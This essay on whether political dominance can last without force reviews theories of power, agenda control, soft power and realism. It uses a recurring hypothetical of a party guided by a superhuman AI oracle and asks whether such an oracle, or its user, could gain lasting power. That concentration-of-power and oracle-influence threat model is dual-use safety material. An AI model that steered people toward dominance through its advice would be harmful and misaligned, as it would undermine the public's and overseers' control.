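# Can Social and Political Dominance Last Without Coercive Backing?

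## What does it mean to dominate without coercive backing?

A party dominates without coercive backing when it steers what others do, on many matters and for a long time, without force protecting its position. Political theorists disagree about whether such a position can last. Some, including Steven Lukes and Joseph Nye, describe how a party can get its way by controlling the agenda, shaping what people want or winning their admiration. Realists hold that political outcomes ultimately depend on who can use force. The question also matters to writers on artificial intelligence, because some of them propose making powerful AI safer by building oracles, which are systems that only answer questions.

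Suppose a political party in a mid-sized democracy gets superhuman advice from an oracle. It asks which promises to make, when to call a vote and what the other side in a negotiation will settle for, and it follows the answers. It wins three national elections in a row and gets its way in every major negotiation with the trade unions, the regions and neighbouring states. Its rivals conclude that they will lose any further contest of votes or arguments, so they start to consider other means. A prosecutor friendly to them could arrest the party's leaders, a group of officers could seize the ministries, or a hostile neighbour could close the ports with warships. The advised party has no militia, no secret fortune and no machines that act for it. Whether it could keep its position depends partly on facts about armies and voters, and partly on what the words in the question mean.

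### Power and dominance

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) considered the idea too broad to be of much use by itself, since almost any personal quality can put someone in a position to impose his will. The political scientist Robert Dahl left resistance out of his definition. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) wrote that A has power over B so far as A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who directs drivers off their usual route has some power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would do so anyway.

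Dahl also put a number on it. If A takes some step w, and B may or may not respond with x, the amount of A's power is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

His example is a student who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely asks the student to read it, the chance doesn't change, so the professor has exercised no power. If the professor threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and the professor's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.98, the difference between the two probabilities. A full description would also give the base of the power (here the right to fail students), the means (the threat) and the scope (the book, and presumably little else).

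The advised party looks strong on this scheme. Its base is good advice, its means are speeches, offers and timing, and the amount of its power is large wherever people vote or bargain. Its scope is doubtful, because we cannot infer from three election victories how far the party can change the probability that a particular colonel keeps his men in barracks. Weber's two words about resistance matter here because a voter who changes her mind has stopped resisting, but the colonel may not have.

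Both definitions involve a capacity to get others to act, or refrain from acting, as one wishes. Dominance is power of this kind that covers many matters, lasts, and is hard for the others to end. A mugger has power over a passer-by for a minute, while a slaveholder has dominance over the people he enslaves. Most of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) use "domination" for something unjust. "Dominance", by contrast, is a neutral term, so the advised party might have it and govern well.

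Two points from that philosophical literature apply here. The first is that a party can dominate without doing anything. A slaveholder too lazy to interfere with the people he enslaves still has them in his power, because he could interfere whenever he liked. The second is that this idea needs a limit. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that if the mere capacity to interfere is enough, the idea becomes far too broad to describe real social relations, and if actual interference is required, the idea loses what made it distinctive. One way to limit it is to require that the power be lasting and broad, which a mugger's is not.

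Keith Dowding observed that for any person, some coalition of others could stop him from doing a given thing. Students could throw out their lecturer if they all acted together. If that possibility amounted to domination, everyone would dominate everyone. Lovett answers that only a "latent team" counts, meaning people who have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. The students are not a latent team, but the diners and staff of an expensive restaurant probably are when a homeless man walks in to use the toilet. Rulers, like any dominant party, live among people who could remove them together. Whether the "cannot easily end" condition holds is therefore partly a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

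### Four ways to clear a square

Suppose a government wants to clear a crowd from a public square. Police who carry the protesters away are using force, meaning physical violence or constraint. An officer who threatens to jail anyone still there in ten minutes is using coercion, which is getting compliance by force or the threat of harm. An engineer who shows the crowd the cracks in the building above them is using persuasion, because she gives them true reasons to leave and lets them decide. An official who spreads a false rumour of a gas leak is using manipulation, which influences people through trickery or pressure rather than reasons. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that Dahl's definition of power covers all four.

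Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, draw these lines differently. They use "power" only for compliance won by the threat of sanctions, and "force" for what is used when the threat fails. A robber who says "your money or your life" and receives the wallet has exercised power, but one who has to kill for it has used force. They also imagine a sentry who orders three men to halt. The first stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, not because of the gun. The second, a saboteur, runs for the gate and is shot dead, which is force without power. The third wants to die and walks on in order to be shot, so if anyone has got his way, he has. Bachrach and Baratz would call most of what the advised party does influence, which changes the label but not the problem. Their distinction between threat and force is still worth keeping, because a threat that works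 takes little effort, while one that fails has to be carried out or dropped.

They also listed what a threat needs to work. Its target must understand the demand, regard the penalty as a loss, mind that loss more than giving way, and believe that the penalty will come. They argued that Indian protesters successfully defied the British by sitting on railway lines because the protesters knew that the British valued human life above obedience.

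The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces an older view, running from Aquinas to twentieth-century legal theory, in which coercion covers both force and the threat of it. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay narrowed the word to threats that succeed. The older usage suits the advised party better because its rivals would use both force and threats. An arrest applies force to one person and serves as a warning to her colleagues, much as a prison holds its inmates with both walls and penalties for escape.

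### Economic pressure and deception

Economic pressure is a borderline case of coercion. Weber refused to call a big bank's power to dictate terms to smaller ones authority, and grouped it with the influence that comes from skill in discussion or from erotic attraction. He added that the transition from such influence to authority is gradual, with many steps between debt and debt slavery. But John Stuart Mill thought that preventing a man from earning his living could be as effective as imprisoning him.

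Philosophers since Nozick have mostly tried to settle such cases by comparing them with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and an offer if it does not. A travel agent who will give you a holiday only if you pay is making an offer. The test is harder to apply when the person making the proposal also set the baseline. In David Zimmerman's example, an employer prevents anyone from building a boat on an island, then offers a pittance to a destitute man there. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, while others reply that the coercion lies in preventing the boats. *Coercion as enforcement* divides the field along a similar line, between an approach that ties coercion to force, violence and similar powers and one that counts any threat that puts pressure on the will. It favours the first approach as more fundamental.

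In asking whether dominance can last, it helps to distinguish the harm a party threatens from whether force backs the threat. If the advised party keeps a neighbouring state in line by threatening to ruin its exporters, it coerces that state, because it gets compliance by threatening harm, even though no soldiers back the demand. If the neighbour responds with a naval blockade, it also inflicts economic harm, but it does so by force, so the two sides are no longer using the same kind of instrument.

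Deception is the other hard case. Robert Goodin defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against what the target would otherwise have wanted. A candidate who hides a policy that most voters oppose fits this definition. Noggle doubts that it covers all manipulation. The "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 American presidential campaign, in which a small child counts petals until a nuclear bomb goes off, worked by fear and contained no obvious lie. Other tactics change the situation rather than people's beliefs, as when a majority redraws electoral districts. An oracle could recommend any of these tactics.

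Bachrach and Baratz classed manipulation as a form of force because its victim has no real choice. That seems too broad. A deceived voter does choose, though on bad information, and nobody has used or threatened force against her. A party that became dominant by lying would therefore have done so without coercion. A bluff, however, can be both deceptive and coercive. Someone who threatens violence he cannot carry out has no force behind him, but he still coerces people because he gets compliance by threatening harm. He can do this only until somebody tests the threat.

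### Who obeys the winner

Legitimacy is the belief, among those ruled and those who carry arms, that they ought to obey the ruler. A sergeant who voted for the losing side but still salutes the new president is acting on this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* separates the belief from the normative question of whether a regime deserves obedience, which people can be wrong about.

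Winning an election gives the advised party legal command of the state's force, including the army, the police and the prisons. Weber's account of rule shows both the value and the limits of that command. He defined *Herrschaft*, usually translated as domination or imperative control, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. Ruling any large number of people normally requires a staff who can be relied on to carry out orders. Custom, affection, pay and ideals all tie the staff to their chief, but Weber judged that even together these are not a reliable basis for rule, and that the staff must normally also believe the chief has a right to command. He expected rule to be relatively unstable where pay alone holds the staff. He allowed that a ruler may be so secure over helpless subjects that he stops justifying himself to them, but even then the terms on which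 his own guards accept him shape his rule.

Legal command of an army, then, counts as coercive backing only while the army obeys. In Bachrach and Baratz's example, a famous general who calculates that the President lacks the will or popular support to use his constitutional powers may ignore or defy his instructions. Soldiers, police or officials defect when they refuse a ruler's orders, and a government can lose an army this way without any fighting.

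### Owned, borrowed and absent backing

Coercive backing is force that protects a position. It is owned when the holder of the position commands the force, as a warlord commands his followers. It is borrowed when others supply it, as in Weber's example of a worker who gives orders to nobody but whose claim to his wages a court will enforce, through bailiffs if necessary. It is absent when no one would use force on the holder's behalf. A fashionable salon whose guests dread exclusion nearly fits this case, and Weber thought a salon could come very close to authoritarian rule without being a system of authority.

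Dominance without coercive backing is rarer than it looks. In a settled country, most influence that seems independent of force relies on it indirectly. The bank that dictates terms to its competitors relies on courts that enforce loans, and even the salon relies on police who would remove a man carrying a club. Hobbes argued that whoever performs his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" without some power to compel. The same worry applies to the advised party's negotiating victories. A treaty or a coalition agreement is a promise about later conduct, and even superb advice on how to obtain the promise does not by itself make anyone keep it.

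During its first campaign the advised party has only borrowed backing, from the courts and police who protect every lawful party. After its victory it also has owned backing, on paper. The three plans of its rivals strike at different points:

- Arrests turn the borrowed part around, since the police and judges who used to protect the leaders now hold them.
- A coup tests the owned part, and succeeds if enough soldiers follow the plotters or stay at home.
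- A blockade by a foreign navy can succeed though every soldier in the country stays loyal, if the country has too few ships.

We have a clear case of a winner without coercive backing only if the first two plans work or if the party never commanded any force. The blockade is a case of too little force.

### Winning a position and holding it

There is little dispute, even from realists, that talk can win positions. Candidates do it at every election, and diplomats do it without military force present. The dispute is mainly about whether a party can hold its position once the losers stop accepting the kind of contest they keep losing. A party that wins by talk has its advantage in contests like elections, which have a date, rules and a count. To hold its position, it must survive every attempt to remove it, while its rivals can choose when and how to act and need to succeed only once.

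Past success is also a weaker basis for dominance than it seems. Weber described charismatic authority as resting on followers' devotion to a person they believe has exceptional gifts. A leader who fails for long, especially one whose followers stop benefiting, is likely to lose it. Chinese emperors did public penance for floods, droughts and defeats, and such misfortunes could even force them to abdicate. A party famous for never losing would have some authority of this sort. It would help the party while the victories continued, but a failure the party could not explain away would probably damage it more than it would damage a government without that reputation.

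### Why the question arises for oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and distinguishes systems that say what ought to happen (advisors), systems that answer a given question, and systems that only predict. The advised party's oracle is mostly an advisor. An agent, by contrast, is an AI that carries out tasks by itself with tools or machines. An oracle is attractive because it cannot send money, move troops or build anything, so a person has to act on each answer before it has an effect. The worry is that a very capable oracle could still change the world deeply because people would follow its answers. In a parable from Dahl's article, a company president announces policies and everyone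 complies, but an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him beforehand. A party that always follows its oracle could be in the president's position, which raises the question of who holds the power. A separate question is how much the user could gain, even if the oracle is honest and wants nothing. If good advice is enough to win and keep dominance, whoever gets to ask the questions could gain enormous power even though the AI only gives answers. If dominance needs force that advice cannot supply, the user gains less and must still find soldiers.

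## How can anyone dominate without threatening anyone?

The advised party is safest if its rivals never approach a colonel. Before they do, somebody must have a grievance and conclude that ordinary politics will not help. A party that could prevent either would have less need of soldiers. In *Power* (2005), an expanded edition of his 1974 essay, the political theorist Steven Lukes gives the best-known account of how this might work. He distinguishes three faces of power: winning open decisions, keeping matters off the agenda, and shaping what people want. He thinks power is most effective when it is least visible to observers.

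### Winning open decisions

The scheme grew out of an argument over who ran American cities. In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter described a city of half a million people in which a small circle of men settled policy and kept everyone else in line with warnings, the loss of jobs and, in extreme cases, violence. Three years later C. Wright Mills made a similar case about the whole country. In 1958 Dahl wrote scornfully that neither man had seriously tested his claim on specific decisions. Anyone who believed in a ruling elite, he argued, should say exactly who belonged to it, collect a fair sample of important decisions on which it disagreed with other people, and check whether it regularly won.

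Dahl ran his own test in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported it in *Who Governs?* (1961). He looked at decisions about urban redevelopment, the public schools and the parties' nominations for office. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had blocked someone else's proposal and whose proposal had failed. He then counted each person's successes and defeats. Different people had the most success in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought voters had more influence than the count showed, because politicians kept the next election in mind.

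Someone who applied this method to the advised party would find the same winner in every field, unlike Dahl in New Haven. The oracle would help mainly by forecasting, since a party that knows which proposals will pass can put those forward and drop the rest. A perfect record could therefore mislead, because a party that proposes only what would have happened anyway has no more power than Dahl's man on the street corner.

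The record also creates a political problem, because every success in it is a public defeat for someone who knows who beat him. If the advised party dominated only by winning votes, it would keep producing the people most likely to call the prosecutor.

### Keeping matters off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl had counted only the disputes that reached a decision. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), and more fully in a later book, they argued that a group also has power if it creates or strengthens barriers that keep a conflict out of public view. They called this "nondecision-making". A demand for change may be suppressed before anyone voices it, fail to reach the people who could act on it, or be defeated when officials carry out the decision. To detect any of this, an observer has to look beyond council meetings and ask people what they would complain about if they thought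 anyone would listen.

Their own study of Baltimore, which Lukes summarises, describes both the technique and its failure. The mayor and business leaders kept black residents' demands from becoming dangerous by making certain appointments, setting up task forces on poverty and backing some welfare measures. Black residents eventually gained access to city politics through open struggle, including riots. Lukes finds the study thin because it covers the decisions of particular leaders and leaves out the institutions that had long kept black residents from even trying to enter city politics. For the advised party, the outcome matters more, because measures that can contain petitions, such as task forces, could not contain riots.

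The advised party could control the agenda without hurting anyone, and many of the losers would never know they had lost. Its oracle might suggest which rival to bring into the cabinet, which unpopular bill to attach to a tax cut, or which small reform would reduce demand for a large one.

The best evidence that such control can work for years comes from Crenson's (1971) *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, a study of why some American cities took so long to make an issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, Crenson first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the make-up of the population explained the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organisation.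 East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it acted.

US Steel did very little to keep air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary. For a long time, its reputation alone was enough. When activists did raise the issue, the company's executives nodded sympathetically, agreed that pollution was terrible and did nothing to help or oppose them. One activist said later that something might have come of it if there had been a fight. Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to see whether Gary was typical. Dirty air tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Issues also crowded each other out, and where people were concerned with attracting business, they tended to ignore the smoke.

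It is hard to call Gary's silence consent, since hardly anyone prefers to breathe smoke. Lukes treats the residents' interest in not being poisoned as scarcely open to dispute, provided that clean air does not put people out of work. In a town that depended on one employer, it might have. A steelworker may have known that he wanted clean air and kept quiet because he judged that it was not worth the risk. The company did not have to threaten him, because he could work out for himself what it might do. Crenson's comparison cannot distinguish this kind of fear from indifference, because both produce silence.

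Comparing the two cities also cannot separate the effect of the dominant company from that of the strong party, because Gary had both. The wider survey suggests that the effect of parties varied. Clean air benefits everyone a little, so party leaders who traded in specific favours usually had no reason to promote it. Where industry was thought to be powerful, however, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, because the party wanted to gain influence with industry.

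US Steel's method would only partly suit the advised party. A reputation for always winning might deter opponents from making proposals, as US Steel's did. But the party would have to win the next vote to keep that reputation, while the company's rested on mills that employed the town. Gary's silence also ended largely because the federal or state government threatened to act. The company still influenced the rules that followed, but it had kept the matter off the agenda only until someone stronger took an interest.

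### Shaping what people want

Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz all looked for people who disagreed with those in power, although Bachrach and Baratz searched more thoroughly. Lukes asked about people who have no disagreement because somebody has shaped what they want. He regarded shaping people's wants as the supreme exercise of power, and thought it happened through ordinary means such as schooling, the mass media and control of information. He found an example in Dahl's own book, where the patricians who ran New Haven in the early nineteenth century had an indispensable advantage because the populace shared their belief in their right to govern. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used the word "hegemony" for a whole social order that rests largely on such agreement.

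It is hard to tell people who have been led to accept their position from people who accept it freely. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that anyone who claims to know a class's "real" interests can never be proved wrong, because they can attribute every disagreement to false consciousness. Lukes accepts the burden of proof. To claim that A has shaped B's wants, a researcher must give reasons to think B would otherwise have wanted something else, and explain how A did it.

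Lukes admits that the evidence will always be indirect. It can come from what people do when control relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they get a chance to leave an inferior position. In the Indian caste system, which can look like a hierarchy that everybody accepts, lower castes often took up the diet and rituals of the Brahmins to rise, although in theory the rules forbade it. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality.

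This evidence supports Lukes's diagnosis, but it also suggests that this way of ruling can break down. In each case, we can tell that the consensus was imposed because people broke with it once they saw an opening. If somebody had shaped a population's wants completely, there would be no such evidence, so nobody can say how common that is. The caste hierarchy lasted for many centuries, but always with punishments for people who broke its rules.

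If the advised party managed to shape wants, an observer would see its rivals' supporters gradually lose interest in their own causes. Researchers have tested how well AI systems persuade people, but changing someone's answer to a question is much easier than changing what he wants from life. Lukes is also unsure whether honest persuasion is power at all. If the party gives voters good reasons and they accept them, it has caused them to think differently, which looks like power. But they have judged the reasons for themselves, so the change seems to be their own doing. He sees no way to resolve this conflict. In 1974 he defined power as affecting people in a way contrary to their interests, but by 2005 he thought this a mistake, because someone can also be powerful by serving other people's interests. An advised party that governed well would therefore still be powerful.

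### Fear and consent in a mining valley

John Gaventa, supervised by Lukes, applied the three faces to Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982; first published 1980) asked why glaring inequality there had produced so little rebellion. It combined a history of the valley since industry arrived with a study of its politics in Gaventa's own day. In his later summary, the elite first shaped decisions over resources to its own advantage, then gradually kept threatening issues off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness that led people to accept an unjust situation.

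The early history contains signs of consent. A British-backed company, the American Association, arrived in the late 1880s, built a boom town and acquired an estimated 80,000 acres in and around the valley. Southern Exposure's *In Appalachia*, a campaigning magazine article from the early 1970s, quotes praise from that period for the company's "parental character". In 1891 townspeople filled the opera hall for a three-hour meeting to thank the company's officers.

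Families in the hills told a different story about how the company got its land. Some had sold for a dollar an acre or less. Others said the company's men had a landowner jailed and then offered to post his bond in exchange for his land, or burned out those who refused to sell. These accounts are hard to check because many of the courthouse records have burned or disappeared.

By the early 1970s the company owned about 85% of the valley. Coal mining jobs in the county had fallen from 1,230 in 1952 to 282 in 1958, and most of the men had to look for work in northern cities. Lewis Lowe, who had worked in the mines for 46 years, got three days' notice in midwinter to leave his home with his wife and six children, because strip miners wanted the ground. A community council tried for five years to get land for new homes and industry and failed, and the company refused to consider releasing even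 half an acre for a clinic. Its general manager said openly that everyone would be better off if the people left. We can explain why tenants of such a landlord stay out of politics without assuming any hidden influence on their desires.

The residents' own words also count against deep consent. According to Southern Exposure, people sitting on the porches of company-owned houses would point to a mountain and remark, "They stole it from my daddy." They had kept the grievance for generations but didn't expect complaining to help, and with reason. Gaventa's *Power and powerlessness* gives a chapter to the union protest of 1929 to 1933 and how its opponents put it down.

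Clear Fork Valley is therefore a poor example of dominance without coercive backing. The company's title to the land had value because courts would uphold it and officers would remove people who stayed after an eviction. With the state's backing, the company could usually get its way with a letter. The case shows how little force a dominant party may need to use, but a company without court protection would have been in a very different position.

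Lukes describes situations in which two causes are each enough to produce a result, so it makes no sense to ask which of them made the difference. Silence in a company town may often be like this. A resident might both admire the company and fear it, and either would be enough to keep him quiet. We can't tell from his silence which would have been enough alone. The advised party would have only admiration to rely on.

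### Hidden resistance

The political scientist James Scott thought that Gaventa had asked the wrong question, and that the real puzzle was why people with so little power so often overestimate their chances. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished the "public transcript", the deference subordinate people perform in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say and do among themselves. A researcher who sees only the performance will mistake it for consent. Scott allowed that people may sincerely accept a low position in some circumstances, for example when juniors expect to become seniors later.

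Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, conceded that he might have missed resistance that people hid from him, and called this one of the most useful critiques of his book. Two large community organisations have since grown out of small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled. Both began with research that documented how unequally the land was owned, which suggests that facts can move people to act even after a company has kept them quiet for decades. Election returns would not have revealed this organising. About 80% of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump in 2016, while local groups were fighting mining companies over taxes and strip mines.

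Resistance did not end dominance, however. Gaventa and Schwartzman's *Power and Just Transitions* followed the same valley through the decline of coal and described new forms of power that emerged alongside the old ones.

Lukes accepts that much resistance is covert but thinks it very unlikely that this fully explains why subordinate people comply. He borrows a list of possible reasons from the sociologist Charles Tilly. Subordinate people may be rebelling in secret, getting something worthwhile in return, or seeking esteem or identity within the system that exploits them. They may not recognize their interests, force and habit may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to rebel. Lukes says Tilly's last entry, "All of the above", is clearly correct.

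The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner criticized Lukes's kind of explanation on different grounds. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) they argued that ruling ideas have mostly united the ruling class. For much of history rulers had only weak means of spreading their ideas among the poor, and modern workers have complied mainly because they need their wages. The political scientist Adam Przeworski similarly argued that workers consent to capitalism while they can improve their lives within it, and that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". Lukes can accept much of this, since he calls material benefit a major part of the explanation for every economic system. He still thinks that beliefs shaped by power help explain why people comply.

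If Przeworski is right, the advised party could best keep people content by making them better off, and good economic advice would help. But such consent lapses when the benefits stop, and it does little to win over rivals who lose from the party's success. If Abercrombie, Hill and Turner are right, the party should also worry less about the beliefs of the average voter and more about those of its own officials and officers.

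In one respect, Scott's argument favours a party that threatens nobody, because people hide their opinions from those they fear. An oracle that relies on polls, letters and conversations would have better information about people who feel free to complain, and so would give better advice.

### Admiration between states

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, brought the idea of power without threats into international politics when he introduced the term "soft power" in 1990 to answer people who predicted American decline. A country has hard power if it can get what it wants by threats or payments, and soft power if other countries want what it wants because they find it attractive. Nye attributed this attraction to a country's culture, its political values when it lives up to them, and its foreign policy when others see it as legitimate.

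Nye argued that soft power need not rest on hard power. He cited the Vatican, where popes have influenced millions of people without a significant army. The Soviet Union lost much of its appeal when it invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, even as its military strength grew.

The Vatican's history supports Nye's view only in part. Italian troops took Rome from the Pope in 1870. His influence over Catholics elsewhere survived without armed protection, but it had not stopped an army from taking his territory. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Gramsci noted that the Church fared worse where politics violently broke its contact with the faithful, as in the French Revolution. He called its losses there "incalculable". Even a church that relies on attraction needs priests who can preach, and a hostile government can arrest them.

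Nye also recognised that attraction is hard to steer. In his 2004 book, excerpted in the course readings *Joseph Nye and Soft Power*, he warned that soft power "depends on willing receivers". He also described how the Saudi royal family helped to spread Wahhabism, a strict form of Islam, to placate the clergy. The doctrine attracted people, but this helped Osama bin Laden, who wanted to overthrow the royal family. The advised party could have the same problem if it made its programme popular and a rival promised more of it.

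Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* (2012) tests whether foreign public opinion of American foreign policy affects what governments do. It combines surveys from 58 countries with those countries' decisions in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Opinion had a large effect on whether governments committed troops to the war, even after accounting for differences in hard power, but a much smaller effect on policy towards the International Criminal Court and votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Goldsmith and Horiuchi concluded that opinion matters most on issues the public cares about. However, their data come from one unusual year, and governments can shape public opinion as well as follow it.

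According to Nye's figures, less than 15% of the Turkish public had a favourable opinion of the United States in 2003. In March of that year the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States' unpopularity deprived it of an ally's help and a second front, but it still overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks by another route.

The United States has cut its spending on attracting people abroad twice since the Cold War. Between 1989 and 1999 the budget of its Information Agency fell by 10%, and by the end of the decade the agency had 6,715 employees, down from 12,000 in the mid-1960s. American-funded radio had once reached half the Soviet population every week, but just before the September 11 attacks only 2% of Arabs listened to the Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Nye thought the cuts were a serious mistake, though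 the two audiences were so different that the listening figures cannot show how much the cuts mattered.

The second round was much deeper. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes of the United States Agency for International Development and halted most Voice of America broadcasts. A Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries that spring found that favourable opinions of the United States had fallen in most of them within a year, including from 61% to 29% in Mexico and from 54% to 34% in Canada. The Alliance of Democracies reported that the country's net score, positive minus negative views across about 100 countries, fell from +22 in 2024 to −5 in 2025. In early 2026 the consultancy Brand Finance still ranked the United States first in its Global Soft Power Index, but the American score had fallen more than any other country's.

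These figures do not isolate the effect of the cuts. Mexicans and Canadians depended little on American aid or radio, but they faced new tariffs, and Canadians heard an American president talk of annexing their country. This suggests that American policy and threats were the main cause, which fits Nye's view that a legitimate foreign policy is a source of soft power. The surveys also measure opinion, not government conduct. If Goldsmith and Horiuchi are right, lower approval should change what governments do mainly on matters their voters care about, and less in routine diplomacy.

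### Threats made in words

In a 2005 article, Lukes argued that soft power is too blunt a concept because it covers every way of getting people to want what you want, whether you give them good reasons or mislead them. This difference mattered to him because some influence helps people judge for themselves and some prevents it. Nye replied that he meant the term as a description, not as praise. He said that bad people can have soft power, and that manipulating people is not necessarily better than coercing them.

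Nye's reply is fair, but the distinction also affects how long influence lasts. A voter who supports the advised party for good reasons will still have those reasons after an investigative journalist reports what is in the party's files, but a voter the party has tricked may turn against it.

Janice Bially Mattern went further in another 2005 article. She argued that speakers create attraction through language, and that they sometimes do so by a kind of threat, which she called "representational force". The speaker describes the situation so that listeners cannot refuse without giving up a valued part of their identity. Her main example was President Bush's declaration after the September 11 attacks that every nation was either with the United States or with the terrorists. A government that saw itself as a member of the civilised world could not easily stay neutral after that. On her view,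 soft power can work by coercion even when nobody mentions military force.

If losing a valued identity counts as harm, this is coercion, even though no force backs the threat. It is less clear how much attraction works this way. A student who applies to an American university because of its laboratories, for example, faces no such threat. Bush also commanded the strongest army in the world, so his words are poor evidence of what words alone can do.

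The advised party could still use the technique. Its leader might say that anyone who leaves the coalition is siding with the enemies of democracy, and a wavering minister who thinks of herself as a democrat might stay. The threat works only on people who value the identity and accept the speaker's account of what it requires. An officer who believes the party is ruining the country can think of himself as a patriot for moving against it, and his fellow plotters will agree.

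## Why do realists say that influence rests on force in the end?

Realists start from the case of that officer. A party can win over almost a whole country and still lose its position to a few hundred armed people it failed to persuade, if nobody will use force against them. On this view, argument, admiration and habit work only within limits that armed people allow. Several writers have defended this view for different reasons, and some of their arguments prove much less than others.

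### Prophets and promises

In the sixth chapter of *The Prince*, written in 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli discusses people who try to found a new political order. He thought they start from a weak position because everyone who did well under the old order opposes them, while the people who would gain from the new one hold back, partly because they do not trust anything new until they have long experience of it. When the enemies see an opening, they attack with conviction, and the friends defend half-heartedly. The outcome then depends on whether the founder has to ask others for help or can use force. He wrote that founders who have to ask always do badly, and so "all armed prophets have conquered, and the unarmed ones have been destroyed."

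Machiavelli argued that people are easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded, so a founder needs some way to hold them when they stop believing. His example of an unarmed prophet was Savonarola, a friar who led Florence by preaching until the crowd lost faith in him and his enemies had him executed.

Machiavelli's examples are weak evidence that leaders need arms. He names Moses, Cyrus, Theseus and Romulus as armed founders, but at least two of them are legendary. Christianity also spread for almost three centuries without an army, even though the Romans had executed its founder. The explanation is more useful. Support for any leader rises and falls, and an armed leader can wait for it to recover, while an unarmed one may lose everything the first time it drops. An oracle could help by making such drops rarer and smaller for the party it advises.

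Thomas Hobbes reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone changes his mind. *The Sovereign*, a modernised chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), extends his worry about bargains to moral rules in general. People often want to be just and merciful, but pride, partiality and the desire for revenge pull the other way, so Hobbes concludes that "covenants without the sword are merely words." If no power is strong enough to protect a person, he will rely on his own strength, and he is entitled to do so.

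In this argument, force gives people assurance. Two neighbours who both want peace may still arm themselves because neither can be sure of the other. A judge with bailiffs lets both stop arming, though the bailiffs may hardly ever have to act.

Hobbes overstated how weak promises are without force behind them. Traders who expect to deal with each other for years often keep their promises without a court, because a cheat loses future business. This works when the victim of a broken promise can still retaliate. A merchant who loses one shipment can refuse to sell the next, but a party whose leaders are in prison cannot punish the people who put them there by refusing to negotiate next year. Repeated dealings therefore protect the advised party's ordinary bargains much better than they protect the party itself.

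In his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He added that force is the means specific to the state, though not its normal or only one. A school or a church can also teach, pay and inspire people, but it may use force only as far as the state permits.

This statement is weaker than it first appears. Weber said that a government has to be able to stop others from using force on their own account, and that people have to accept its right to do so. He did not say that people obey each law because they fear the police. Winning an election gives the advised party a claim to this monopoly, but the word "successfully" leaves open whether the claim will hold up against the officers who want to seize the ministries.

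### Force between states

No one holds a monopoly on force internationally, and twentieth-century realists mostly wrote about relations between states. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr divided political power into military power, economic power and power over opinion. He ranked military power highest because war is the last resort in international relations, according to a chapter on realism from the online publisher E-IR. Carr took opinion seriously, writing when dictatorships were using radio and film for propaganda, but he rejected the belief that it could replace military and economic power. Many supporters of the League of Nations had expected public disapproval to restrain aggressors, but Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 in spite of it.

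The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States live without a government above them, so each has to plan for the possibility that another will use force at any time. Waltz concluded that force between states is the last resort and also the first and constant one. The possibility of war makes governments moderate their demands and settle disputes before anyone fights. He compared this possibility to the right to strike. Most wage negotiations end without a strike, but both sides bargain differently because one is possible.

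If Waltz is right, we cannot measure the influence of armies by counting wars, which also makes his claim hard to test. When a small state gives way to a large neighbour and neither mentions force, the small state may be afraid, may agree, or may not care. A realist who attributes every concession to military power has the same burden of proof that Lukes accepted for claims about hidden power over people's wants.

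Waltz also distinguished sharply between politics among states and politics within them. Citizens do not normally have to prepare for attacks by their neighbours, because a government with a monopoly on legitimate force protects them. His argument therefore does not apply directly to a party that competes in elections. It begins to apply when that monopoly breaks down and each side has to work out which army units will fight for it.

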